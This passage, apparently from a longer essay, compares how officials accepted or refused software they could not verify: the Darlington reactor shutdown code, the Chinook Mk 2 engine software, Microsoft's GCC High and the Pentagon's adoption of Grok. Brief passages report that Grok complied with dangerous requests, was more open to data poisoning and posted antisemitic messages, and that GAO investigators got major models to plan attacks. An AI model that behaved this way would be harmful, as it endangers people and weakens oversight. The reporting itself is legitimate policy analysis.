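A government can refuse a model without losing sales or falling behind a less careful competitor, which gives it a real advantage over a company deciding for itself. But a company needs to know what evidence would change the answer, and in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about its testing arrangements. If the grounds for a refusal are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it is correct, and other developers cannot learn from it which faults to fix. The government's refusal also came after release, so customers who depended on the two models lost them for 19 days.

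A buyer can refuse a model without stopping others from using it. Semafor reports that on the day OpenAI released Astra, the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only in restricted form. An organisation that treats a developer's decision to release a model as sufficient reason to use it gives up the option to refuse.

### Judging one's own product

Companies have an obvious conflict of interest when they decide whether a model they want to sell is safe enough to release. OpenAI's rules explicitly allow it to take competition into account. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk.

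A rival's release of a similar model can be a reason for a company to release its own. If criminals can already use the rival's model to attack hospitals, withholding a similar one may prevent few attacks, and it deprives the hospitals of a tool for defending themselves. But this argument works only if the two models and their safeguards are similar, which a company can rarely check from outside. Accepting it also lets the least careful company set the standard for the rest. If every company may use the argument, each can cite another's release, and nobody has to show that the total risk is acceptable.

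The refusals in 2026 count against the most cynical version of the objection. OpenAI delayed one valuable model and shelved another, and Anthropic put off training a third. A company that cared only about sales might have done the same to protect its reputation, particularly after the Hugging Face incident, but the effect on users would have been similar. These cases don't show how often the same companies had comparable doubts about a model and released it anyway, because outsiders learn only about the refusals that companies announce and the releases that go wrong.

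Frontier AI companies say they would find it easier to hold back together. In September, Anthropic's leaders urged the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the idea. In a later proposal, OpenAI argued that a company can lose ground to its competitors if it holds back alone, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI suggested limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. At each limit, every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further.

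OpenAI wants the first of these checks to measure how well people can monitor a model. That is a demanding choice for OpenAI, whose own Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The proposal does not specify where the threshold should be or what a developer would have to show to pass.

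## What happened when safety-critical software could not be verified?

Long before modern AI, officials had to decide whether to use software that their own reviewers could not show to be safe. In the late 1980s, Canada's nuclear regulator withheld approval of a reactor's emergency shutdown computers until its reviewers were satisfied. Britain's Ministry of Defence released a helicopter into service in 1993 even though its reviewers could not show that the engine control software was safe.

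### The Darlington shutdown systems

The Darlington nuclear station in Ontario has two independent shutdown systems, which engineers designed differently so that one mistake would be less likely to disable both. They were the first safety systems in a Canadian nuclear plant to rely on software. In the talk *Parnas Tables*, Kelly, a retired engineer from the station's operator, counts about 7,000 lines of code in one language and 13,000 in another. The regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, had concerns about the software by 1987.

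By the late 1980s the station was ready to start, but the board had no experience of judging a computerised safety system. *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) explains that the operator, Ontario Hydro, and the reactor's manufacturer had tested the software rigorously, but their requirements documents were not detailed enough. Without a precise statement of what a program should do, a reviewer cannot tell a mistake from a deliberate choice. More testing would not have solved this, even if anyone could have tested for long enough to show that the software almost never fails.

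The board asked David Parnas, a computer scientist, for advice. He proposed an inspection in four steps, to be carried out for each shutdown system:

1. The companies write a mathematically precise description of how the system should behave, based on the existing documents and their engineers' knowledge.
2. A team of analysts works through the code and makes a table of what each subprogram does.
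3. A separate team compares these tables with the description and works out whether any difference affects the system's behaviour.
4. The companies present the results to the board at a meeting run by an independent consultant.

The tables relate each output directly to the inputs and leave out the intermediate steps that make code hard to follow. For an invented subprogram that shuts down a reactor when the pressure is too high, the table might be:

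| Pressure reading | Shutdown signal |
|---|---|
| Above 100 | On |
| From 95 to 100 | Same as before |
| Below 95 | Off |

If the description requires the signal to come on at 100 or above, the two differ at a reading of exactly 100, and the analysts have to decide whether that matters. They had to make this comparison for every subprogram in both systems. Parnas, Asmis and Madey recommend this kind of systematic comparison for many safety-critical uses of software in *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants*.

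The inspection took place in 1989 and 1990, and the board granted a licence in 1990. Wassyng and colleagues call the delay "extremely costly" because the plant was otherwise ready to run, but they don't say how much it cost.

The licence was conditional and lasted for a limited number of years. The board was satisfied that the shutdown systems would work correctly and safely, but it did not allow Ontario Hydro to change them. After any change, reviewers might have had to repeat the whole inspection to find out whether the software was still safe. The board also required Ontario Hydro to redesign the software so that engineers could maintain it.

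During the redesign in the 1990s, engineers listed the changes they expected to need and confined each to a single part of the program. They also specified constants as ranges, so that a later adjustment within the range would not need a new proof. Lawford and Wassyng's *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems* describes how the engineers checked the new design against the requirements while they were still developing the software. They then checked the code against the design, so each comparison was much smaller than the one in 1990. The regulator audited the finished product by examining one "slice" of it in detail. The developers could not predict which slice the regulator would choose, so they had to get all of it right.

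### The release of the Chinook Mk 2

In 1990 the Ministry of Defence ordered an upgrade of 32 Royal Air Force Chinook transport helicopters to a new standard, the Mk 2, for £143 million. The upgrade included a computer system called FADEC, which controls the flow of fuel to the two engines. According to Hansard (1997), the record of Parliament, a Chinook had already been damaged during a test of an early version of FADEC in January 1989, and the engine's manufacturer, Textron Lycoming, later paid just over $3 million in compensation.

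The ministry's test centre at Boscombe Down wanted to verify the FADEC software by static code analysis, in which analysts examine a program without running it. It hired a specialist firm, EDS-Scicon, which sorted the anomalies it found into four categories. The National Audit Office reports that the firm stopped after examining 18 per cent of the code, by which point it had found 21 anomalies in the most serious category and 154 in the next. In the firm's view, well-developed software should have few or none of the first kind and only a small number of the second. If the rest of the code was similar, the whole program contained about 117 of the first kind and 860 of the second.

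EDS-Scicon stopped its static code analysis because the way the software was written made it unsuitable for full verification by that method. Computer Weekly's *Chinook report slams flawed MoD procurement methods* attributes the decision to the number of anomalies. The ministry then ended the contract, arguing that static code analysis was Boscombe Down's own policy and that no defence standard required it.

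One anomaly was in the backup part of the system, which relied on an undocumented feature of an Intel processor. Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2* (2010) quotes a document from Boscombe Down that calls this "positively dangerous". EDS-Scicon worried about what would happen if the processor changed. Hawker Siddeley, which had written the software, gave an assurance that the code behaved correctly, but EDS-Scicon was not satisfied.

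The ministry's account of the review was much less alarming. It told Parliament in 1997 that the firm had made 485 observations about 17 per cent of the code, that most concerned errors in the documentation, and that none was considered safety critical. Both accounts can be true, because an anomaly can be a serious fault in how software is written without endangering a helicopter. But Textron Lycoming, which judged these anomalies harmless, was both the system's design authority and its supplier. Even if its judgement was correct, it did not cover the four-fifths of the code that nobody had examined.

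In October 1993 Boscombe Down told the ministry that it could not recommend releasing the Mk 2, because the software could not be verified and the risk was therefore "unquantifiable". It considered a rewrite essential, but listed precautions in case the air force needed the helicopter sooner.

*The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011) identifies the two people who released the helicopter. On 9 November 1993 Sir Donald Spiers, the Controller Aircraft in the ministry's procurement branch, issued an interim release that made the precautions compulsory. Sir Anthony Bagnall, the Assistant Chief of the Air Staff, then authorised the helicopter for service under essentially the same restrictions.

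Crews had to make extra checks before each flight, avoid icing conditions, and land as soon as possible if an engine switched to its backup control or behaved strangely. The release also included a warning that the "Engine Fail" light might come on falsely, in which case it should go out after 12 seconds. The helicopter could weigh no more than 18,000 kilograms, so that it could still fly if one engine failed. This left its carrying capacity about a quarter below what the air force had asked for, but 90 per cent of operations stayed within the weight limit anyway.

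The weight limit was a sensible safeguard because it would work whatever caused an engine to fail. But it protected the crew only if the other engine kept running, and the same software controlled both. It also could not prevent an engine from running too fast, a danger the ministry later changed the software to guard against. None of these restrictions limited how many people the helicopter could carry.

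### The crash of ZD576

On 2 June 1994 a Chinook Mk 2 helicopter, ZD576, flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all 29 people on board. Four were crew, and the other 25 were members of Northern Ireland's security and intelligence community on their way to a conference. The helicopter had arrived at its base in Northern Ireland two days earlier and had flown only 57 hours since its upgrade.

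Nobody has established why the aircraft crashed. It had no cockpit voice recorder or flight data recorder, and the impact and fire destroyed much of the other evidence. The decision to accept the aircraft into service was flawed, but the available evidence does not show that it caused the crash.

There is some evidence both for and against a fault in the digital engine control system (FADEC) having caused the crash of Chinook ZD576. In Hansard's *Chinook ZD576 Select Committee Report*, Lord Jauncey, who chaired a House of Lords inquiry, says that FADEC problems had occurred before the crash, five of them in normal flight. Another arose at Boscombe Down the day before the crash, and staff there could not trace it. The ministry answered, in Hansard (2001), that the wreckage showed both engines working normally until impact, so a faulty FADEC could not have been responsible.

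The engineer who examined the wreckage was more cautious than the ministry. He found no evidence of a malfunction that could have contributed to the crash, except possibly a fault in the radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground. But he could not verify that the helicopter had been in working order. He told Philip and colleagues that he would probably have found signs of any malfunction, but could not be certain.

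The air force's own investigators thought the pilots had most probably chosen too slow a climb to clear the hill, but did not find them negligent. Two senior officers who reviewed the investigation declared both pilots "negligent to a gross degree". The rules allowed dead aircrew to be found negligent only if there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". A Scottish court inquiry in 1996 could not determine the cause, and parliamentary committees in 2000 and 2002 concluded that the evidence did not justify the finding of negligence. In 2011, Philip and colleagues recommended that the ministry set the finding aside and consider apologising to the pilots' families, and the government overturned it that year.

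The 2011 review was about the treatment of the pilots, not the decision to release the helicopter. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee had examined that decision in 2000, called the acceptance flawed and found the ministry's assurances about the software unconvincing. The ministry rejected these findings and pointed out that the upgrade had arrived on time, below budget and with better performance than the air force had required. The National Audit Office had made much the same point. These are real achievements, but they have no bearing on whether the software was safe.

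The families want a public inquiry led by a judge. MyFinanceReporter's *Chinook Justice Campaign Escalates Fight for Public Inquiry After 30 Years* (2025) reports that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, rejected one, that the families said they would go to court, and that key documents will stay sealed until 2094. The Chinook Justice Campaign, which represents the families, has delivered a petition with 50,000 signatures to Downing Street. In July 2026, a victim's son told the Morning Star (*MoD ‘cannot be allowed to win’ over Chinook crash inquiry, say families*) that the argument that it was too late for an independent review must not succeed. Families have also complained to the Information Commissioner about the Ministry of Defence's handling of their private information, according to West Coast Today's *Chinook families take MoD complaints to information watchdog*.

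### A veto and advice

A reviewer needs a veto to stop a system from entering service, because an adviser can at most insist on being heard. The Canadian board had a veto, since Darlington could not run without a licence from the board. Parnas had none, and his doubts mattered only because the board shared them.

Boscombe Down advised a ministry that was both buying the helicopter and responsible for certifying it as airworthy. The National Audit Office notes that the ministry had the right to weigh this advice against other factors, including the manufacturers' views. Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2's safety-critical backup system was faulty* reports that in May 2000 the ministry told the Public Accounts Committee that its software experts at Boscombe Down were there only to give advice.

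The test centre could stop its own test flights of the Mk 2, but it could not stop the air force from flying the helicopter. Test flights stopped in June 1994 while the manufacturers dealt with technical questions, and resumed in October. Philip and colleagues say that such pauses were not unusual and did not invalidate the existing clearances, but this meant the squadrons could fly the helicopter for four months while its testers waited for answers.

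Boscombe Down may have weakened its objection by attaching the list of precautions. Spiers could adopt the list, release the helicopter and reasonably say that he had acted on the advice. Leaving the precautions out would have been irresponsible, since the air force might have flown the helicopter without them. But an adviser who objects and also lists precautions should expect the official to adopt the precautions and go ahead. In the ambulance service, the medical director could safely offer the same kind of list if the head of operations also needed the director's written agreement to proceed.

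Advice can also fail to reach the person in charge. When the ministry first presented the crash investigation to the defence secretary, it did not tell him that the investigators and the senior officers disagreed about the pilots, or how high the standard of proof was. The Public Accounts Committee also noted that these senior officers were responsible for keeping the Mk 2 in operation, and questioned whether they could appear objective.

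### Who had to prove what

In Canada, the companies had to show that their software was correct. When their documents turned out to be inadequate, they had to write better ones before the board would license the station.

In Britain, the burden of proof fell largely on the reviewers. The software was also hard to check, and the analysis was abandoned for that reason, but the release went ahead. The National Audit Office calls Boscombe Down's continuing concerns "unsubstantiated", which is fair if it means nobody had found a fault that would bring down a helicopter. But Boscombe Down was objecting that nobody could check for such faults, and the abandoned analysis was good evidence of that.

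The ministry later did some of the missing work. It rejected EDS-Scicon's proposal for a limited rewrite but shared the cost of documenting the software again in a form analysts could use. Textron Lycoming finished the new documentation in 1996. The manufacturer also produced an improved version of the software, and the ministry gave the Mk 2 its full release in September 1998, almost five years after the interim release.

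The helicopter's record in those years partly supports both sides. By November 1997 the air force had logged 519 incidents with the Mk 2, of which 70 involved FADEC. The ministry attributed 36 of those to faults in the system, including 17 in the software, so the software did have faults, as Boscombe Down had feared. But a parliamentary committee concluded in 1998 that the fleet appeared to be operating reasonably safely and reliably.

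The burden of proof can shift in the same way in an ambulance service. If the head of operations asks the medical director to name a patient whom the AI system would misjudge, the director probably cannot, and the system will go into use. The head of operations could instead ask the supplier to show that the test included callers who need an interpreter. The supplier would then have to find the recordings or accept a narrower use.

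### Could they afford to wait?

The delay at Darlington cost Ontario Hydro a lot of money, but the reactor could do no harm while it was switched off. Delaying the Chinook might have led to deaths. The older Mk 1 was unreliable, the fleet was still recovering from the Gulf War, and the upgrade programme was taking helicopters out of service. In Northern Ireland, the armed forces had moved most troops by helicopter since 1988, after a terrorist attack on an army bus. With too few helicopters, some soldiers would presumably have had to travel by road again.

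This is the best argument for the release, and it may have justified some flights, but not all of them. Taking 25 people to an annual conference was important but routine, and one of the base's two Mk 1 helicopters had not yet been replaced. The ministry could have reserved the Mk 2 for tasks that nothing else could do, or limited the number of passengers until somebody had verified the software. The cause of the crash is unknown, so nobody can say whether restricting the Mk 2 to those tasks would have prevented it, but a passenger limit would have put fewer people at risk on any one flight.

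Because waiting had different consequences in each case, it is also hard to tell how much the veto mattered. A regulator with power over the Chinook might have felt the same pressure and released it with the same restrictions, though it would at least have had to take formal responsibility for the decision.

### Code that people could read

Both groups of reviewers could read the code line by line, a great advantage that reviewers of a modern AI system lack. The Darlington software had about 20,000 lines, and analysts could state exactly what each subprogram did. Even in the abandoned review of FADEC, reviewers found specific mistakes and could locate them in the code. In both cases, "unverifiable" meant that the software did not suit the available technique, and engineers knew how to fix that by rewriting or documenting the software.

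The inspection at Darlington worked because analysts could divide the software into small pieces and compare each piece with a precise description of correct behaviour. Reviewers cannot do this for an AI system that sorts emergency calls. A learned system has no written rules to divide up and check, and the reviewers have no precise description of correct behaviour to compare it with.

An official who copied the Canadian board and refused an AI system until somebody had verified it in this way might therefore never accept it. That may be right for a reactor, but the head of operations would do better to ask for evidence the supplier can produce, such as the results of running the system silently on live calls.

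Reviewers can still use the Darlington method on the ordinary software around a model. The ambulance service's fixed rules for patients who are not breathing would fit in a short table, and so would the rules for the switch that returns calls to the call-takers. The head of operations could also copy the board's ban on changes, because each monthly update to the model raises the same problem as a change to the shutdown software.

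## How were recent government systems approved despite reviewers' doubts?

In two recent US cases, as with the Chinook, officials approved a product after their own reviewers objected. The first was GCC High, a version of Microsoft's email and office software for sensitive government data. It isn't an AI system, but its review is unusually well documented because the news organisation ProPublica obtained internal memos, emails and minutes. The second was Grok, an AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The Pentagon agreed in February 2026 to use Grok in classified systems.

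### Microsoft's missing diagrams

The federal government set up FedRAMP to check each cloud service once, so that every agency could rely on the result. The small FedRAMP team could not keep up with demand, so many agencies reviewed products themselves against FedRAMP's standards and started using those products while they waited for FedRAMP to finish.

Microsoft hired an outside firm to assess GCC High, as the rules required, and the Justice Department then did its own evaluation. In early 2020 Melinda Rogers, the department's deputy chief information officer, approved GCC High and soon deployed it across the department. The product reached FedRAMP that April.

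FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how data moves between servers and where it is encrypted, because anyone who intercepts unencrypted data can read it. Microsoft said drawing these for every service was too challenging, so the reviewers suggested starting with its email service, Exchange Online. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where data is encrypted and decrypted. The reviewers then supplied a template, but say they never got enough detail even for email. They told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided such diagrams.

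Microsoft says it gave FedRAMP "comprehensive documentation" and found other ways to share what the diagrams would have shown. John Bergin, the company's main contact with the government, conceded that something was always missing from the drawings, but he blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for them and called its requests a "rock fetching exercise". He may be partly right, but two people who had helped build cloud services for federal customers said Microsoft's own engineers had struggled to map its products, which rest on decades-old code. If so, Microsoft may have been unable rather than unwilling to produce the evidence, which is hardly more reassuring.

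The outside assessors also had doubts. In 2020 Coalfire and Kratos, two firms that Microsoft had hired, privately told FedRAMP that they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment, according to a former FedRAMP reviewer. Kratos says it would never approve a product it could not fully vet, and it stands by its official recommendation of GCC High.

In October 2023 Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, ended the review after his staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft. The company would have to start again if it still wanted authorisation. One reviewer told the Justice Department, "We can't even quantify the unknowns," and said the team had found a problem whenever it managed to examine a previously opaque part of the product. Boscombe Down had similarly called the Chinook's risk "unquantifiable".

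Microsoft and the Justice Department objected. At a meeting that December, Bergin argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the reviews that the department and the outside assessor had already done. Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, sat beside him and criticised FedRAMP's work, according to two people who attended.

Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review with a new team. The team set the diagrams aside and tried to examine Microsoft's evidence directly. It got through only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, but found "fundamental" problems, including in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". When ProPublica read the findings to Bergin, he called them "pretty damning".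 Microsoft says FedRAMP never sent it the findings.

FedRAMP authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024 despite reviewers' doubts. It set conditions for continued oversight and warned agencies in an attached report that the product carried unknown risks.

### How use made refusal too expensive

The team's summary gives its main reason for not refusing, which was that refusal would affect agencies "already using" the product. This had come about in several steps:

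1. The Justice Department deployed GCC High around the time FedRAMP's review began. A refusal then would have disrupted one department.
2. The department's approval put GCC High on FedRAMP's public list of products as "in process". Other agencies took the approval as a sign that the product met federal standards, and adopted it.
3. Defence contractors followed. The Pentagon required their cloud services to meet FedRAMP's standards, and Microsoft marketed GCC High as meeting them. A refusal could now put contractors in breach of their contracts.
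4. Leaving became costly and technically difficult for everyone who had moved in. Officials who had approved the product also had a personal stake. ProPublica notes that without FedRAMP's authorisation, Rogers would have been the one to take the blame for a serious hack.
5. FedRAMP kept asking for the diagrams for more than three years instead of rejecting the application, and GCC High kept gaining users.
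6. By late 2024, refusing meant taking a working system away from several agencies, and the reviewers judged a conditional authorisation to be "better value".

All of these steps could have happened without anyone acting in bad faith. The delay hurt Microsoft too, and Bergin complained that it kept the company from selling GCC High "full sail". But Microsoft could still sell the product without the diagrams, so it had less reason to produce them than if every agency had been waiting for FedRAMP's decision.

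More users make a refusal more disruptive, but they also make the evidence more important, because more harm will follow if the reviewers' doubts are right. In early 2020 a hidden weakness in GCC High would have exposed mainly the Justice Department, but by 2024 it could have exposed several agencies and many defence contractors. Barring new agencies from joining until Microsoft had answered would have limited both the disruption and the exposure.

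The ambulance service could likewise lose the option to refuse if its trial gradually became routine use, especially if call-takers left during the trial because they expected to lose their jobs.

Microsoft says that it has met the conditions of its authorisation. FedRAMP now has only about two dozen employees and its lowest budget in a decade to check this. The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, did not answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High but defended the programme in general, citing stronger oversight. It said that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves.

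That leaves nobody clearly responsible for the decision. Agencies often lack the staff for a thorough review, so they rely on FedRAMP. FedRAMP authorised GCC High because agencies were already using it, and the first of those agencies had relied partly on an assessor paid by Microsoft. The Justice Department declined to answer written questions. According to Microsoft, which hired Rogers in 2025, she stands by her department's evaluation and considers FedRAMP's approach "misguided". Microsoft says her hiring was unconnected to the approval.

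Justice Department officials later learned from ProPublica's reporting that engineers in China had helped to service Microsoft's government systems, including GCC High, although the department bars non-US citizens from such work. Microsoft's written security plan for GCC High did not mention these engineers. Microsoft says it told Justice officials about them before 2020, and it has since ended the practice. ProPublica does not report that anyone stole data this way, but the department had used the product for years while some of its officials did not know who maintained it.

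### The warnings about Grok

Grok's reviewers had access to the model and warned about what they found. Most of what is known about their warnings comes from unnamed sources in The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), so the details are less certain than those for GCC High.

Under the Biden administration, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office declined to pursue any use of Grok. Its concerns included that Grok had weak guardrails, that its training data was hard to trace, and that xAI had done too little to find flaws by attacking its own model. In November 2024 the National Security Agency completed a classified review of several language models and found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with other models, such as Anthropic's Claude. These findings deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok.

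In July 2025, under the Trump administration, the same AI office gave xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic contracts worth up to $200 million each. That month, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler messages on X, after somebody had apparently added an instruction to "not shy away" from certain claims.

The GSA had been about to sign a purchasing deal with xAI, but FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* reports that the plan fell through after the posts. Particle.news' *White House Pushes GSA to Restore Grok for Federal Use* summarises an internal email, obtained by WIRED, in which GSA leaders later told staff that the White House wanted Grok back on the purchasing list. The GSA's AI safety team tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 and tried to reproduce the problem. Based on the team's results, the chief data officer's office decided that agencies could use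 Grok 4 within the team's guidelines. In September 2025 the GSA began offering it to agencies for 42 cents.

By February 2026 a GSA team had sent senior officials a much less favourable report. It described Grok's failures as part of "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that Grok tended to go along with dangerous requests when no safeguards stopped it. The two findings may be compatible, since a model can be acceptable within guidelines and unsafe without them. The GSA kept Grok off USAi, its platform for trying out AI models, largely because of safety concerns. Josh Gruenbaum, who runs the GSA's purchasing arm, told The Wall Street Journal that the agency had evaluated Grok rigorously, "followed established procedures" and would keep it on the purchasing list.

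The Pentagon's responsible AI office also sent memos up its chain of command, questioning whether Grok met the government's ethics and standards. The office's chief, Matthew Johnson, stepped down in mid-February, partly because he felt safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter. Asked about this, Johnson pointed to a post in which he praised his team and said it had been "continually faced with impossible situations".

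Later that month the Pentagon signed its agreement with xAI. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* reports that Claude was then the only model available in the military's classified systems. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for "all lawful purposes", because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. xAI agreed to let the military use Grok for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon therefore had a strong reason to want Grok that was unrelated to its test results.

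Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell responded to the reported warnings by saying the department was "excited" to have xAI on board. His statement did not address any specific concern. Musk and xAI did not respond to The Wall Street Journal.

### Who could have refused?

In both cases, some of the people with doubts could only advise, while others had the power to refuse.

| Person or office | What they did | Power to refuse |
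|---|---|---|
| Rogers, Justice Department | Approved GCC High in 2020 | Yes, for the department |
| Coalfire and Kratos | Reportedly raised doubts in private | No, though they could withhold a recommendation |
| FedRAMP's directors | Ended the review in 2023, authorised GCC High in 2024 | Yes, for the FedRAMP authorisation |
| NSA reviewers | Found security concerns specific to Grok | No veto reported |
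| GSA's AI staff | Tested Grok and later warned senior officials | No |
| GSA's leaders | Offered Grok to agencies, kept it off USAi | Yes, for the GSA's own platform and deals |
| Pentagon's responsible AI office | Sent memos about Grok up the chain | No veto reported |
| Pentagon's AI office before 2025 | Declined to pursue Grok | Yes, for its own projects |

The Pentagon runs its own networks and was not bound by the GSA's warnings, so it did not overrule the GSA, although it had good reason to read the GSA's report. It had a more direct duty to consider the memos from its own responsible AI office. Public reports do not name the official who formally accepted Grok's risk on classified networks, or show whether that person read the memos.

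Officials with the power to refuse did so twice, at FedRAMP in 2023 and at the Pentagon's AI office under Biden. Neither refusal lasted. A new director reopened the first, and the second ended after a change of administration. New leaders are entitled to reconsider a decision, but they should be able to point to a change in the evidence. At FedRAMP, the new team rated the product about as poorly as the old team had.

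### Grok in service

The government disclosed in a lawsuit about air pollution that the military was using Grok. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued xAI for allegedly running gas turbines at a data centre without permits. The Justice Department sided with xAI and submitted a sworn statement from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. According to Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, Stanley said Project Maven, the military's AI-assisted targeting programme, was using Grok. The programme's software had enabled US forces to fire over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours.

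It is unclear how much of this involved Grok. The government had acknowledged in March that it was still using Claude in the war, and eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* notes that the filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions by itself. Stanley praised the "greatly increased operational efficiency" that Grok made possible, but the number of targets hit in 96 hours does not show how many were the right ones.

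*Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP* (Kanu, 2026) reports that the same filing called Grok's continued availability "a matter of paramount national security". According to Gizmodo, the government described Grok as one of only three models able to support critical missions on Secret and Top Secret networks. The government was arguing about a power supply, but an official who wanted to withdraw Grok because of the NSA's concerns would presumably hear the same argument. The government made this argument less than four months after the Pentagon signed the agreement, whereas GCC High took more than four years to become that hard to refuse.

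On 31 August 2026 the Department of War also launched Grok on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for unclassified work, seven months later than the secretary had announced. The platform already had 1.7 million users, but that figure does not show how many of them use Grok.

The department said that Grok had received accreditation at "Impact Level 5". Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, explains that this level covers computing environments that store and process sensitive but unclassified data. The accreditation is relevant to the danger that outsiders could read what soldiers type, but it does not show whether Grok's answers are accurate or whether it would comply with a dangerous request.

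Congress has had trouble finding out what other tests took place. Six Democratic senators wrote to the defence secretary about Grok in February. In March, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked in a letter whether the department had tested and evaluated Grok, "as is typical in all other DoD acquisition contexts". It also asked what the department had done about the concerns of the GSA, the NSA and the department's own former responsible AI chief, and requested answers by 30 March. In July, according to MeriTalk, Warren wrote that Congress and the public still had no "meaningful details" about testing and safeguards, and her office set a new deadline of 20 July in a press release. The department may have tested Grok thoroughly and classified the results, but in that case Congress cannot tell whether Grok was tested well or not at all.

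Evidence from Congress's auditors has since partly supported the Pentagon's case. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that investigators at the Government Accountability Office used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to develop detailed plans for attacks. Grok's competitors therefore also help with dangerous requests, and an official who refused Grok for that reason alone would have to refuse them too.

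The auditors' finding does not resolve the NSA's concerns that Grok was worse than other models in certain ways. The Wall Street Journal also reports that government reviewers found Grok more susceptible than other models to data poisoning, in which false or manipulated data corrupts the information a system relies on. For a model that helps to choose targets, this may matter more than whether it refuses to help a terrorist, because an enemy has a strong incentive to plant false data.

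### Missing evidence and bad results

FedRAMP's reviewers mainly lacked evidence, while Grok's reviewers had evidence against the product. Bad results identify a fault that an official can respond to, even though they seem like a stronger reason to refuse than missing evidence. If Grok complies with dangerous requests without safeguards, engineers can add filters and retest it to see whether the results improve. The official can also choose a use in which the fault does little harm. For example, US officials found Grok good at imitating an adversary in war games, where some misbehavior may even be useful.

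An official who has no evidence cannot plan around a system's weaknesses. FedRAMP warned agencies that GCC High carried unknown risks, but a department that read the warning would not have known which data to keep out of the product or which attack to watch for. Missing evidence is much closer to an unbounded failure mode than a bad test result is. It can also look less serious in a review, because reviewers record a failed test as a finding and a missing document as an unfinished task.

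In practice, reviewers usually have some of both. FedRAMP's second team examined two services and found fundamental problems. If both services had them, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini apply to a supplier's past successes would give a 3 in 4 chance of similar problems in the next service. This estimate is rough because there is very little data and the services may differ. But it would be unreasonable to assume that the unexamined services were better.

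### Should an official refuse because a supplier withholds evidence?

A supplier's refusal to share evidence can itself be a bad sign. Suppose that the ambulance service's AI system has already run in another region for a year, and the supplier will not share its error log from there. Suppose also that 1 in 10 such systems has a serious hidden problem, and that suppliers share the log 80 per cent of the time when the system is sound and 20 per cent of the time when it has such a problem. Out of 1,000 suppliers, 180 with sound systems and 80 with faulty ones would refuse. The refusal therefore raises the chance that this system has a serious problem from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent.

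The result depends heavily on how often honest suppliers withhold their logs. If half of the suppliers with good logs keep them private, perhaps to protect patients' confidentiality, the chance of a serious problem is only about 15 per cent. That alone might not justify refusing the system.

A better argument for refusing is that it gets officials better evidence in later cases, even though it may sometimes be a mistake in the individual case. If officials accept systems without the log, a supplier with a bad log has every reason to keep it private. A supplier with a good log will find a way to share it if officials refuse, for example by removing patients' names.

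The best objection to refusing is that it can leave people with something worse. The Justice Department thought the cloud was an improvement on the government's old data centres, and those data centres were no safer because FedRAMP lacked diagrams. Despite the supplier's silence, the ambulance service still has 3,000 clean test calls, and its call-takers still make 400 dangerous errors a year. Also, if any gap were enough for refusal, a reviewer could block any product by asking for something the supplier had never needed to write down, which is roughly what Bergin accused FedRAMP of doing.

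This objection is convincing against a rule that any missing document justifies refusal. It is much weaker if the official refuses only when acceptance depends on a claim that needs the evidence, the supplier should reasonably have it, and nothing else can replace it. By the reviewers' account, all three conditions held for GCC High. Nobody could confirm that Microsoft protected data in transit without knowing where it was encrypted, competitors supplied such diagrams, and the second team's attempt to manage without them also failed.

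The ambulance supplier's log might not meet the third condition, because the service could run the system silently on its own live calls and count the errors itself. The head of operations could then accept the system without the log if the results were good. If the supplier also refused to allow the silent run, the head of operations should refuse the system.

Such a rule is easiest to apply before anyone depends on the product. Once several agencies were using GCC High, a sudden withdrawal might have done more harm than the missing diagrams. FedRAMP could more sensibly have barred new users and given existing ones a deadline to leave unless Microsoft produced the evidence. In early 2020, the Justice Department could have insisted on the diagrams and stayed in its old data centres a little longer.

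## What can an official do when a superior insists?

An official who refuses a product before anyone depends on it may still face pressure to reverse the decision within hours. On 27 January 1986, the day before NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the launch site could be as cold as 18°F (−8°C) overnight. They worried that the cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints, and that a stiff seal might close too slowly to hold back the hot gas. On the coldest previous launch, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and some gas had got past them.

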